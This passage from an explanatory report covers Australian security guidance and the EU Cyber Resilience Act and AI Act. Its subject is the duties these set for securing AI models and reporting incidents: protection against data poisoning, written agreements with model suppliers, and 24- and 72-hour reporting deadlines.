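The agencies also replaced some survey figures with vaguer wording. In the 2025 version, they reported that around 65% of organisations had suffered an AI-related data leak, 13% a breach of their AI systems and 25% data poisoning. In the revised version, they say only that a majority had suffered leaks and that "several organisations" had suffered the other two. They give no reason in the list of changes, but the new wording is easier to defend because surveys define such incidents differently.

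The Australian Signals Directorate's advice is not compulsory, and it tells organisations to prioritise measures based on their own assessment of risk. The agency also acknowledges that the effectiveness of many security tools is hard to verify, which may be another reason companies hesitate to buy them. A customer can still make the advice binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

### What European law requires

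Two European Union laws create duties that affect models, but most of these duties do not apply yet. The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, and the AI Act covers AI systems, with detailed rules for "high-risk" uses such as selecting job applicants.

| Law | Main duty relevant to models | Who has the duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Manufacturers | 11 September 2026 (in force) |
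| Cyber Resilience Act, remaining rules | Meet security requirements and assess new products against them | Manufacturers | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Protect against poisoning and make written agreements with suppliers | Providers of the systems, and their suppliers for the agreements | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in products | The same | The same | 2 August 2028 |

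Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* gives the two new dates, which leave companies with stand-alone high-risk systems 16 more months to prepare.

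Once the European Commission's *Article 15* applies, high-risk systems will have to resist attempts to manipulate them. The article includes measures against the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, but only "where appropriate". It also leaves the choice of technical solutions open, so a company will have to decide whether scanning, signatures or another control is enough, and defend that decision if a regulator questions it.

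The AI Act also addresses the lack of contracts. Under the amended text of the European Commission's *Article 25*, the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies an AI model for it must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary standard terms for these agreements.

Suppose a company uses a language model from Hugging Face to build a tool that ranks job applicants. If the model is general-purpose, its maker and the company need a written agreement, even if the model has an open-source licence. An anonymous account is unlikely to sign one, so the company would probably have to choose a model whose maker it can identify. Using the same model to sort customer mail would not normally require an agreement, because that use is not high-risk.

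The requirement does not cover people who publish more specialised components under a free and open-source licence. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages them to provide model cards and similar documents. The exemption spares volunteers an obligation they could hardly meet, but it also leaves out many of the small publishers whose documentation is weakest. The company that builds the high-risk system still has to secure it, whether or not these publishers help.

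Another provision covers a customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failures, and give access for testing, unless it has clearly stated that customers must not use its system in this way. Many providers will probably add such a statement to their terms to avoid the work.

Part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. Manufacturers must report any vulnerability in their products that they know attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident, to a national response team and the EU's cyber-security agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026). They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours (DLA Piper, *Preparing for the Cyber Resilience Act's September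 2026 reporting obligations*, 2026).

These rules cover software that connects to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. An application that includes a downloaded model could easily qualify. It is less clear whether a set of weights on a hub counts as a product on its own. If attackers exploited a flaw in an application's model-loading code, the application's manufacturer would have to report it, even if someone else wrote the code.

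However, the duty to report does not require manufacturers to look for problems. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* notes that the duty covers products already on the market, including those the manufacturer no longer supports, but depends on what the manufacturer knows. A manufacturer that never scans its models may therefore have less to report than a careful competitor. The broader security requirements that apply from December 2027 should reduce this advantage.

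Many companies may not be ready even for the existing duty. *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026), published by Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanners, cites a survey from more than a year earlier by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research. In that survey, 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Cyber Resilience Act. Some of them may sell nothing in Europe and so have no need to know about it. The rest are unlikely to prepare for a law they don't know about, even if they have the tools and staff to comply.
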